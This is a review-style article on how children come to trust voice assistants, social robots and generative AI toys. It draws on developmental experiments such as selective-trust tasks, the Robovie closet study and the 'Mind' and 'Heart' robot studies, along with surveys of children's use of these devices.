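# Children's trust in voice assistants and social robots, and how it compares with adults' trust

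## Talking devices, and what it means for a child to trust one

Developmental psychologists and researchers who look at how people use computers and robots study children's trust in talking machines. They ask what a child thinks a smart speaker or a small robot is, when the child believes its answers, and whether the child comes to treat it as a friend. They sometimes give adults the same tasks to see whether a child's mistake about a machine is one that adults also make.

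The most familiar of these machines are voice assistants, of which Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri are the best known. They answer spoken questions and carry out spoken commands, usually through a smart speaker or a phone. For most of their history, they worked from fixed material. The software turned speech into text, matched the text to a type of request its designers had foreseen, and then set a timer, played a line written by someone at the company, or read out a passage from a website. When asked what giraffes eat, for example, an assistant gave an answer that a person had written. If a request fit none of the types, the software usually played an apology.

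A social robot has a body, and it talks, gestures and follows human social conventions. Experimenters most often use Nao, a humanoid robot a little under 60 centimetres tall with large round eyes. Hoehl and colleagues (2024) note in *Honest machines?*, a review of work on children and machines, that such robots also appear in kindergartens, museums and homes. In experiments, a hidden researcher often chooses each of the robot's lines, a method called "Wizard of Oz". These studies show how children treat something that looks and sounds like a capable robot, but they show little about how capable any robot on sale is.

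The newest talking devices are AI toys, which are dolls, soft toys or small robots that hold open conversation through a generative chatbot, a program that composes each reply word by word from patterns in a very large body of text. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children and technology, covers three of them in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026): Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a wheeled robot. Speakers have begun to use the same technology, and Amazon announced Alexa+, a generative version of Alexa, in February 2025.

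### What open conversation changed

A company could in principle review every line a scripted device says before a child hears it. Companies can't do this for a generative chatbot, which composes its replies after the child asks, so they rely on filters instead. Common Sense Media's testers, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, rated 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children. The testers asked pointed questions on sensitive topics as well as playing freely, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a family would hear such replies in an ordinary week. It does show that the filters fail under modest pressure.

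Errors also became harder to notice. Even a small child can tell that something went wrong when a device apologizes or answers a different question. A chatbot's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, and the testers heard confident wrong answers about science and history. The old software could also read out a false statement from a bad web page, but it had far fewer chances to be wrong because it attempted far fewer questions.

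The third change is that a child can now talk to a toy about anything, including subjects it responds to badly. Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre of the University of Cambridge spent a year studying generative AI toys and the development of children under five. CHIA, a Cambridge research centre, describes their work as the first systematic study of the subject in *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). Gibson and Goodacre concluded that the toys could support language development but often misunderstood children and handled pretend play and emotion badly. In one exchange, quoted in the Manchester Times' *Are toys with artificial intelligence that 'talk' to young children safe?*, a five-year-old told the toy "I love you", and it replied with a friendly reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

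### How many children use them

Voice assistants are common among children, and their use has levelled off. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,054 parents in May 2025 for *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (McClain, Sidoti and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 37% said their child aged 12 or under used a voice assistant, compared with 36% in 2020 for children up to 11. Chatbots such as ChatGPT were much less common, but their use rose steeply with age. Parents reported that 3% of children aged 5 to 7 used them, 7% of those aged 8 to 10, and 15% of those aged 11 or 12.

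Children report much higher use than parents do. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, and 58% of those aged 9 to 12 said they had used an AI chatbot. Ten months of growth must account for some of the gap between Pew's 15% and this 58%. But Pew asked parents what their child did "as far as you know", and a further 7% of those parents were not sure. The two surveys cannot show how much of the gap is due to growth and how much to parents not knowing.

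Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 in Britain use AI. Of that age group, 11% said they had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

Estimates of how many families have AI toys depend heavily on what counts as one. Klein (2026), in *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'*, reports a Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 US parents of children up to age 8, which found that 15% had bought an AI toy and 49% had bought one or were considering it. A survey of 1,000 British parents by BSI (2026), the UK's national standards body, found that 50% of children up to 16 had received an AI toy or learning device. That category includes smart tablets, according to The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026), so the American 15% is the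 better guide to toys that converse. Survey bodies count social robots, if at all, as toys.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Engineers who study automation define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* (Ragone, Buono and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to children and distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is how competent, reliable, fair and transparent the device actually is. A child's trust in a device may not match its trustworthiness.

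The word "trust" covers two attitudes in this field, which causes much confusion. Competence trust, which psychologists also call epistemic trust, is the belief that an informant (whoever or whatever tells the child something) gives correct answers. Social trust is the belief that someone or something is kind, keeps secrets and can be a friend. Hoehl and colleagues tie competence trust mainly to an informant's past reliability, and social trust to personal relationships and to belonging to the same group. A child can believe what a smart speaker says about rainfall in Peru without wanting to confide in it, or adore a robot that gets sums wrong.

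Calibrated trust matches how reliable the device is on the question at hand. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and undertrust falls short of it. Suppose a device is right 9 times in 10 on facts ("How many legs does a spider have?") and 5 times in 10 on questions about people ("Is my friend angry with me?"). A child who asks it ten questions of each kind and believes every answer ends up with 14 true beliefs and 6 false ones, and 5 of the false ones are about people. Her trust is 100% for both kinds of question, which is slightly above the device's 90% reliability on facts and twice its 50% reliability on people.

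Other ways of treating the same 20 answers, 14 of them right and 6 wrong, come out like this on average:

| The child... | True answers believed | False answers believed | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| believes everything | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| believes nothing | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| believes a random 7 in 10 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| believes facts, ignores the rest | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The third child believes the device 70% of the time, which exactly matches its overall accuracy. But the child doesn't distinguish between kinds of question, and so trusts the device too little on facts and too much on people. The fourth child comes closest to calibration. She misses 5 true answers, but she loses little if the questions were yes-or-no, because a device that is right half the time on those is no better than a coin flip.

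Undertrust is also a problem. Ragone and colleagues note that children may abandon an AI tool after a single error even when it is helping them learn. High trust does not prove overtrust. A child who accepts all ten answers from a device that is always right has done well, and only a test in which the device is sometimes wrong can distinguish this child from a gullible one.

### How researchers measure it

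Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from what a child does or says. Developmental psychologists most often use the selective trust task, which tests whether a child believes one informant more than another. In the usual version, the child first watches two informants name familiar things. One calls a shoe a shoe and the other calls it a spoon. Then the experimenter brings out an object the child has never seen. The child may choose which informant to ask about it and, once the two have offered different names, may also say which name is right. Hoehl and colleagues separate these two responses, seeking information and endorsing it, and note that researchers do not always record the second.

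An advantage of the design is that the child doesn't need to understand the word "trust". But it shows only which of the two the child trusts more. A child who picks the robot over a person who has just called a shoe a spoon may trust the robot a great deal, or may just trust it slightly more than the person.

In a simpler test, a single device gives an unfamiliar object a new name, and the experimenter checks whether the child adopts it. Almost any child will look trusting in this test, because the child has no other name in mind and loses nothing by accepting this one. Adults pick up new words in the same way.

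Behaviour outside word games is a closer measure of social trust. Researchers record how much a child tells a robot about herself, whether she will share a secret with it, or whether she copies what it does. Hoehl and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschool children copied Nao's actions even when they obviously served no purpose, much as children copy people. The children may have trusted the robot's competence, assuming it must know something, or they may have wanted to get along with it. Sharing a secret can also reflect nearly opposite beliefs about the robot. One child may tell it a secret because it seems kind, and another because she thinks a machine won't repeat it.

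Researchers can ask children directly through questionnaires, but most existing ones suit adults. Their wording comes from settings such as aviation and online shopping. They also tend to measure a general inclination to trust technology (dispositional trust) instead of the judgment a person forms after using a particular system (situational trust). Ragone and colleagues wrote a child's version that covers both, starting with a sample of 289 children and checking the final structure on 85, a small number for that kind of analysis. The answers fitted a single underlying dimension. A single score is convenient, but it can hide the difference between a child who finds a device pleasant but inaccurate and one who finds it accurate but creepy.

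Children may also mean something else by "trust". Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. Some of the younger ones deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. A child who thinks this way could tick "I trust it" on a questionnaire without believing what the device says. Ozturk and colleagues complain that neither a tick nor a thumbs-up reveals the reasoning behind it.

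Two studies can report opposite results about children of the same age without either being wrong. One may have measured which informant children prefer and the other how much they believe an informant, or one may have measured trust in a device's competence and the other affection for it. People's reports about themselves can also differ from what they do, even in adolescence. In Ofcom's research, a quarter of the teenagers who said they could recognise AI-generated content failed to pick out the AI-generated image when tested.

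### The common view

Public warnings about these devices mostly assume that children trust them too much and that adults know better. Common Sense Media's assessment of AI toys describes "trustful young users" encountering plausible-sounding errors. In NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, says it is "developmentally" natural for young children to be trustful. Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey gives some support to the assumption about children, since only 35% of those aged 9 to 17 knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. But the survey included no adults, so it cannot show that adults know better, and a child who gets that question wrong may still doubt a silly answer.

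Hoehl and colleagues interpret the experiments as conflicting with the common view. They argue that young children are more easily swayed by humanlike features, while older children and adults are more inclined to overtrust machines as sources of information. Whether children trust too much depends on what they do when a device is wrong and which questions they bring to it. Only studies that give children and adults the same task can show whether adults know better.

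## What kind of thing children think a talking device is

Researchers ask children what they think talking devices are, partly because the answer is interesting in itself and partly because it might explain when children believe them. A child who thinks a smart speaker has a mind might wonder whether it is guessing or cross with her, while a child who thinks it is a kind of recording has no reason to. Psychologists use the word anthropomorphism for attributing thoughts, feelings or other human qualities to something that isn't human.

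### How researchers ask

A child can say a device isn't alive and still think it gets sad, so researchers ask about many qualities one at a time. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, did this with 127 American children aged 4 to 11. Each child watched three videos of about 20 seconds each, which showed an Alexa speaker answering a man's questions, a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) finding its way around a bedroom, and the humanoid robot Nao reciting lines from a film.

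After each video, the experimenter asked whether the machine could think, feel pain, get scared and tell good from bad, among other things. Some questions were indirect, such as whether Nao would feel hungry if it missed breakfast. A child who said yes then chose between "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot", so answers ranged from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot). To assess moral standing, the experimenter asked whether it was okay to hit or yell at the machine. She also showed the child a picture of a person and a picture of a computer and asked which the machine was more like.

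Young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the subject, and Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the youngest children's scores. Drawings avoid this problem. Xu (2020), in *Learning with Conversational Agents*, interviewed children about a Google Home Mini speaker and had them draw it. Some drew an object, some a living thing, and others a mixture of the two or something that was neither.

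Researchers can also stage an event and see what children make of it. The best-known example put a robot in a closet.

### Robovie and the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot from a Japanese laboratory. According to *I, Robovie*, a WNYC Studios podcast episode about the experiment, the sessions took place in 2007, so none of the children had grown up with a voice assistant.

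Each child spent 15 minutes with the robot, Robovie. It shook hands, talked about coral at an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie that it had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. The robot said this was unfair, its feelings were hurt and it was scared of the dark. She led it into the closet anyway, and another experimenter interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

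These are some of the answers, as percentages of each age group:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote for president | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 |

Each column represents 30 children, so one child accounts for about three percentage points and small differences mean little. But the drop at 15 is real. On combined scales for mental, social and moral standing, the 15-year-olds scored lower than the two younger groups together, while the 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ reliably.

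Almost all the children (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, 54% said it was wrong to put Robovie there, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which counted children as reasoning morally only if they called the act wrong, thought it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and gave a reason to do with fairness or harm. For a person, 74% of children passed this test, compared with 31% for Robovie.

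### A new category?

When the interviewers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% wouldn't choose, including one who called the robot "half living, half not".

A year earlier, Kahn, Reichert and colleagues (2011), in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction*, had proposed that robots with personalities may belong to a new ontological category (a basic kind of thing, such as a person, an animal or an object). The 2012 paper explains the idea with a color. Someone asked whether an orange object is red or yellow would understand the question, but neither answer is right, because orange is a mix of the two and a different color from either. In the same way, a machine that talks, moves by itself and seems to have wishes might not fit either "alive" or "not alive".

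The 38% is the most direct evidence for this proposal, and the mixed moral answers also support it. Most children thought Robovie had feelings and deserved its turn in the game, yet very few objected to somebody owning it. They would not have given this combination of answers about a person or about an object such as a broom.

But the children might have said nearly all of this about a dog. People buy and sell dogs, don't let them vote, and still think it wrong to shut a frightened one in a dark closet. So the children's moral answers don't by themselves require a new category. But children see the robot, unlike a pet, as having a mind without being biologically alive. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which 4- and 5-year-olds rarely credited a robot dog with biological properties but did credit it with psychological ones.

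The children who met the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the Alexa speaker and Nao rated each on a scale from 0 (a lot like a computer) to 5 (a lot like a person). Nao averaged 2.1, Alexa 1.1 and the Roomba 1.0, all closer to a computer than a person. Flanagan and colleagues also found that children's beliefs about Alexa's emotions correlated with their beliefs about its thinking, while for the Roomba, beliefs about emotions correlated with beliefs about hunger and pain. They conclude that children form separate, sensible beliefs about each type of machine and have no single theory of robots. If that's right, children place different devices at different points between person and object, and calling that whole range one new category adds little.

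### Pretending, politeness and the price of a microphone

Children who talk about a robot's inner life may not mean it literally. Severson and Carlson (2010) asked whether such children are "behaving as or behaving as if". The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued for "as if". In his view, people treat a robot much as they treat a character in a play, following its troubles with genuine interest without believing that the troubles are real.

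Kahn and colleagues give three reasons to think the children were not just pretending. The weakest is that the children kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them, but children can keep up a game for an hour. The second, that what the children did agreed with what they said, is stronger but still compatible with pretending. The strongest comes from an experiment by Rachel Severson on 7- and 10-year-olds. When a child said that something had feelings, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it could feel. Children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo, a robot dinosaur. This shows that the question can detect pretending, but the evidence for Robovie is indirect because nobody asked the children who had met Robovie.

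Politeness is harder to assess because it can keep children from correcting a robot, but it is also evidence that they treat the robot socially. At one point Robovie admired the child's "orange" shoes, which were not orange. Of the 90 children, 58% let the mistake pass, and 37% of those later explained that they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. One child didn't want to embarrass a robot he had only just met.

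The children's answers to one question suggest that they weren't just being polite and telling the adult interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear. She told each child that another child thought a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that was right. A person was in fact controlling it, and agreeing would have been easy, but 81% of the children disagreed.

The children thought the robot ran itself, but an operator was giving it abilities that no robot had at the time. The robot had also just told them that it had feelings. Both facts limit what the experiment can tell us about children's opinions of robots, because their interview answers probably also reflected some willingness to believe what the robot said about itself, which is a form of trust.

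Children's answers about whether it is wrong to hit or yell at a device are ambiguous too. In the study of household machines, their disapproval hardly varied between the vacuum cleaner, the speaker and the humanoid, averaging 1.8 to 1.95 on a scale from 0 to 3, although they thought the vacuum cleaner less able to think than the other two. Some children may have objected in order to protect someone's property. One 10-year-old said that yelling was wrong because "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly", while another said that the robot would feel really sad. Flanagan and colleagues would have given both children the same score if both had rated yelling equally wrong.

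### What changes with age

Younger children attribute more thought and feeling to devices than older children do. In Flanagan and colleagues' data, scores for thinking and related abilities fell by about 0.16 points with each year of age. Alexa's average score was 1.06 and the children's average age was seven and a half. If the decline is steady, a 4-year-old would give Alexa about 1.6, between "a little bit" and "a medium amount", and an 11-year-old would give it about 0.5, between "no" and "a little bit". Scores for hunger, pain and fear fell faster, by 0.18 to 0.25 points a year depending on the machine, with the steepest decline for Nao.

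The tendency to say yes can't explain all of this, because the decline also appears where children had to choose between two descriptions. The experimenter told the children that someone had programmed a machine to do something harmless, and asked whether it had to do it or could choose to do something else. The odds of answering "could choose" fell by 37% with each year of age. When the action hurt someone's toe or made someone cry, most children under 10 thought the machine could have chosen not to do it, but very few thought it had hurt the toe on purpose.

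Children's ratings of whether a machine was more like a person or a computer did not change reliably between ages 4 and 11. Young children seem to know that they are dealing with a machine, and over the next few years they learn how little machines can do or feel.

As children get older, they also begin to mind when a machine looks too human. Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019), in *Creepiness Creeps In*, showed 240 people aged 3 to 18 a short film of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Some saw its humanlike face from the front, and others saw only the wiring at the back. Adults find the face creepier. Children under about 9 found both views equally creepy, while older children found the face creepier. The researchers suggest that a very human robot disturbs only people who already expect machines not to have minds, and that children take years to form that expectation.

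It is less clear why these attributions decline. As children get older, they also become less willing to see human qualities in animals and spirits, so the change may have little to do with technology. Or children may learn from devices that disappoint them. One 6-year-old was sure that Alexa couldn't get upset because she had tried it, and Alexa had replied that it wasn't sure about that. However, the number of types of device each child had encountered did not predict their answers. This is a crude measure because it leaves out how often children used the devices and what for.

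The decline also doesn't follow a fixed timetable. At 12, 70% of children still thought Robovie had feelings, whereas 11-year-olds gave low scores to machines they had seen for 20 seconds on a tablet. A robot that holds a conversation and complains of being scared gives an older child much more reason to think it has feelings. Something similar may be happening with generative AI. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), children rated an AI character called SmartBot about as able to think and decide for itself as a person named Ms. Shelby, but less able to experience things. The ratings did not differ by age. The paper suggests that software without a physical presence may blur the line between person and machine and so delay the usual decline. One null result can't establish that, but it is a reason not to assume that figures for vacuum cleaners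 and scripted speakers apply to chatbots.

### Does a child who sees a mind believe the device?

The best-known evidence on how children's ideas about a device relate to their trust in it concerns the mental abilities they think it has, rather than how human it seems. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020), written for the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman in which 60 three-year-olds did the selective trust task with two Nao robots as the informants. On video, one robot gave a woman the right names for familiar things, and the other got every name wrong. Afterward the children answered questions about whether the robots could think and choose for themselves (which Brink and Wellman call psychological agency) and whether they could feel pain or fear.

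In Brink and Wellman's study, children preferred the robot that had been right, and the preference was stronger in children who credited the robots with more agency. They interpret this to mean that children who see a robot as a thinking agent treat it as they would a human teacher and keep track of its mistakes.

They then repeated the experiment with 47 other three-year-olds, replacing the robots with two faceless blobs that they called "machines". A hand pulled a string to make each one talk, in the same robotic voice as before. These children noticed which machine had been right, but they didn't consistently believe it afterwards, and how much agency they saw in the machines made no difference. This fits the idea that agency matters, but the blobs differed from the robots in other ways. They didn't interact with the woman in the video as the robots had, and they spoke only when somebody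 pulled the string. The link in the first experiment also doesn't show what caused what, since a three-year-old who follows the questions better might score higher on both measures.

In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) describe the evidence that perceived minds affect children's trust in robots, including Brink and Wellman's, as mixed. This may be because earlier researchers treated having a mind as a single quality that a robot could have more or less of. People tend to distinguish between thinking, feeling emotions, and having bodily sensations such as hunger. A child who thinks a robot can feel love still has little basis for judging whether it knows the names of things.

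### The "Mind" and "Heart" robots

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi separated these beliefs by telling children what each robot was like. They ran three experiments with 287 American children aged 6 to 9, mostly over Zoom. The children saw pictures of Nao robots that differed only in color. The experimenter said that the "Mind" robot could understand things, figure out how to do things, remember and make choices. The "Heart" robot could feel happiness, sadness and love, and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "Body" robot could feel hungry, tired, sick or in pain. A fourth robot had none of these abilities.

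In the first experiment, 95 children rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). They rated all three robots with abilities as much more like themselves than the robot without any (about 1.9 versus 0.4), and were more eager to befriend and learn from them. However, the descriptions didn't mention what each robot could not do, so children could have imagined that the Heart robot was clever too.

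The second experiment, with 96 new children, closed that gap. The experimenter now added that the Mind robot couldn't feel things in its heart or body, and so on for the others, and checked that each child had understood. She also asked how smart each robot was. The average ratings were:

| Question | No abilities | Mind | Heart | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 0.52 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
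| How much would you want to be its friend? | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| How nice is it? | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| How much would you like to learn from it? | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| How smart is it? | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |

Children found the Mind robot, which could think, and the Heart robot, which had emotions, equally similar to a child, but they wanted to learn from the Mind robot and thought the Heart robot was the nicest. These differences grew with age. Six-year-olds rated the Heart robot about as smart as the Mind robot, as if they assumed that a robot with one human quality had others. Between ages 6 and 9, ratings of the Mind robot's smartness stayed roughly level, while ratings of the Heart and Body robots' smartness fell. By nine and a half, children thought the Heart and Body robots were no smarter than the robot with no abilities.

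Ratings only measure opinions, so the third experiment had children choose which robot to believe. It involved another 96 children and left out the robot with no abilities. Half of the children did a factual task, in which two robots gave different names to an unfamiliar object and the child said which name was right. The other half did a social task, in which they heard how many stickers, toys or cookies two robots had each given to a box for children who had none, and said which robot's amount they would give. Each child made nine choices, three for each pair of robots.

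In the naming task, children believed the Mind robot over the Heart robot from about age seven and a half. At that age they chose it roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the estimated rate of growth would bring the figure close to 80% two years later. Younger children showed no reliable preference. In the sharing task, children of every age copied the Mind and Heart robots about equally often. From age eight and a half, children preferred the Mind robot to the Body robot in both tasks. They had no preference between the Heart and Body robots in either task.

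The result for names agrees with the ratings, and I would give it more weight than the result for sharing. To avoid steering the children, the experimenter never told them how many stickers each robot had given, so they were choosing between two unknown numbers. The sharing task could therefore hardly distinguish a child who admired the Heart robot's kindness from one who didn't care about it. The third experiment also went back to the original descriptions, which didn't list what each robot lacked. The finding that the gap between the two tasks widens with age was only just statistically significant.

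The experiments also leave unclear what "Mind" meant to the children. A child could prefer a robot that can figure things out and remember them because she believes it thinks, or only because she expects it to be well informed. The experiments do count against the idea that whatever makes a robot seem more human makes it more believable. Feeling love or hunger made the robots seem as humanlike as thinking did, but by about age eight and a half, children were less willing to believe the loving or hungry robots about what things are called. Before about seven and a half, children seem to believe a robot they think of as loving about as readily as one they think of as clever, which matters for toys that profess affection. None of these robots gave an answer that a child could check.

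## How children weigh a device's record of right and wrong answers

A small child has few ways to check what a device tells her, but she can remember whether it has been wrong about things she already knows. If a smart speaker calls a cup a shoe, she has reason to doubt it when it later names a tool she has never seen. The selective trust task tests whether children use this kind of record. Psychologists first ran it with people and puppets, and later with machines.

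### The task, step by step

Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019), in *What? That's Not a Chair!*, ran a full version with robots at a daycare centre in Winnipeg, Canada. Each child, aged 3 to 5, sat at a table with an experimenter and two identical Nao robots called Casey and Taylor. An assistant in the room controlled what the robots said.

In the history phase, the experimenter showed the robots four familiar things: a ball, a car, a dog and a plate. One robot named them all correctly, while the other got every name wrong, calling the ball a chair, for instance. The children also named the things, which confirmed that they knew the right answers.

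The test phase used objects that few children would recognise, such as a honey dipper and a lobster cracker. One robot called one object a "ferber", and the other robot gave the same made-up name to a different object. The experimenter then asked the child for the ferber, and handing over an object counted as siding with the robot that had named it. Each child did this four times. A child who ignored the robots' records would side with the accurate robot about half the time.

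In a harder version, each robot called its object a "gilly", and the experimenter asked for the "cheena", a word neither robot had used. A child who trusts the accurate robot should work out that its object is the gilly, so the other must be the cheena.

Of the 21 children who started, two were too shy, one was afraid of the robots and one handed over both objects every time. The remaining 17 sided with the accurate robot 71% of the time when the experimenter asked for the ferber, reliably above chance, but only 43% of the time when she asked for the cheena, no different from guessing. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suspect that the extra step of reasoning was too much for the children, or that they forgot which robot was which, since the two looked and sounded alike. A child who fails to favour the accurate informant may therefore be forgiving the other's mistakes or may just be confused, and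 the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Other researchers give each child a single informant and test whether the child accepts its name for a new object. Beforehand, one group of children hears the informant name familiar things correctly, and another group hears it name them wrongly. The difference between the groups measures how much the wrong answers reduce children's trust. Researchers can add two groups who hear a person instead of a device to test whether mistakes reduce trust in a device more than trust in a person.

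### How children treat people's mistakes

Experiments with human informants show what to expect if children treat machines like people. Tong, Wang and Danovitch's (2020) meta-analysis, *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, covered 51 studies of children aged 3 to 6. Children favoured the more knowledgeable of two informants, with a medium-to-large effect, and 4-year-olds did so more than 3-year-olds. Children in these studies also favoured socially appealing informants. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, children from about age 4 prefer to learn from people who are nicer, more familiar, older or stronger.

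The two preferences can conflict, for example when the informant who knows more is unpleasant. Tong and colleagues pooled these cases separately and found that children aged 4 to 6 consistently chose the informant who knew more, but 3-year-olds did not. A child who hears a robot name things correctly and a person name them wrongly may face the same kind of conflict, if she sees being human as a social advantage.

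The evidence on accuracy is less consistent than the pooled effect suggests. Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, describe the results on informants' past accuracy as inconsistent even when the informants are people. These results may depend largely on how extreme the informants' records are. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) gave children informants who were right all the time, three-quarters of the time, a quarter of the time or never. Four-year-olds picked out the more accurate informant in every pairing, but three-year-olds did so only when one informant had made no mistakes.

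Nearly all the experiments with machines compare an informant that is always right with one that is always wrong, which is the easiest comparison for a 3-year-old. Real devices are usually right and sometimes wrong. If 3-year-olds judge machines as they judge people, a child who can tell which of those two robots is better may still miss the difference between a smart speaker that is usually right and one that is right less often.

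### The first computers and robots

In 2013, Judith Danovitch and Reem Alzahabi ran the task with two computers instead of two people. According to Geiskkovitch and colleagues' summary, children aged 3 to 5 relied on the computer that had been right about familiar objects when they needed to know about an unfamiliar one. So children could keep track of a machine's accuracy even when it had no face or body.

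Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues (2016) tested children's trust in robots, varying the robots' social behaviour but not their accuracy. According to *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021), 17 children aged 3 to 5 at a US preschool spent about six minutes with DragonBot robots. One robot was contingent, meaning it responded to the child at the right moments, and the other was not. Children were more willing to believe the contingent robot. Good timing can therefore make a robot more credible to preschoolers, although it isn't evidence that the robot knows anything.

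Brink and Wellman's 3-year-olds did not consistently believe the more accurate of two faceless blobs, which complicates Danovitch and Alzahabi's result for computers. Age may explain the difference, since Danovitch and Alzahabi's children ranged up to 5 and were older on average. Either way, young children can trust a machine less because of its mistakes. None of these experiments included a person for comparison, so they don't show whether children judge machines by the same standard as people.

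### Children forgive a wrong person more than a wrong machine

In 2017 and 2018, Li and Yow (2024, *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*) tested 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. Each child watched a robot or a human adult name familiar objects, either correctly or wrongly. The same informant then named unfamiliar objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted the names.

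Children believed the accurate robot about as much as the accurate adult, whatever their age. After wrong answers, the older children doubted the robot and the adult about equally, while the younger children doubted the robot more than the adult.

Li and Yow's earlier conference abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, apparently covers the same children and reports the gap for the sample as a whole. Young children tend to believe what people tell them even after those people have been wrong, which psychologists call a trust bias. Li and Yow interpret the gap to mean that preschoolers extend this bias to adults but not readily to robots.

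In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over 4 years old on average, to a voice assistant, a robot or a human that was either accurate or inaccurate. The children believed the voice assistant and the robot when they had been right and doubted them when they had been wrong, but they generally believed the human either way.

The researchers also asked each child beforehand how much agency the informant had. The answers helped explain how much a child trusted the voice assistant or the human, but not the robot. This adds to the mixed evidence on whether children believe a machine more when they think it has a mind.

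One plausible reason for the leniency toward adults is that children have far more experience of them than of robots. Suppose a child's experience of adults counts as 20 remembered right answers, and her experience of robots as 2. If each informant now names four things correctly, she has never known either kind to be wrong, and she believes both. If each gets four names wrong, the adult's record becomes 20 right out of 24, or 83%, and the robot's becomes 2 out of 6, or 33%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in Singapore, where children trusted the two informants equally after right answers but trusted the adult more after wrong ones.

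This account doesn't easily explain the effect of age, though. Older children have known more adults who were reliable, so they should be more forgiving when an adult is wrong, but Li and Yow found that they no longer gave adults special treatment. Older children may have learned to judge each adult individually. Geng and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that 3- and 4-year-olds weigh social considerations as well as knowledge when they decide whom to believe. A young child may accept a strange word from an adult because contradicting an adult is awkward, but feel no such pressure from a smart speaker. Under either explanation, children are right to distrust a device that calls a ball a chair, and they show poorer judgment when they trust a human who is wrong.

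### When children prefer the machine

Other experiments suggest nearly the opposite. In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) had 111 children aged 3 to 6 watch videos in which a robot and a human appeared together and named things. Both were reliable in one group, only the human in another, and only the robot in a third.

Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that children favoured whichever informant, human or robot, had been reliable, both when choosing whom to ask about a new object and when deciding whose name for it was right. When both had been reliable, they leaned towards the robot.

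Children also liked the robot better, and were more likely to choose it as a friend, as a teacher and as someone to tell a secret to. Stower and colleagues report that children tended to pick the unreliable human, but not the unreliable robot, as the one who did things on purpose. This doesn't fit well with the idea that children are more lenient with people, because a child who thinks a woman called a cup a shoe deliberately has a better reason to distrust her than to distrust a robot that made a mistake. But the child might also think the woman was joking, in which case her answer isn't evidence of whether she knows the names of things.

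In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (2023), Li, Liu and colleagues showed Chinese children videos of a Xiaomi smart speaker and a woman giving conflicting answers. In the first experiment, with 90 children aged 4 to 6, neither informant had a record of right or wrong answers. The children tended to favour the speaker, and the 6-year-olds did so more than the younger ones.

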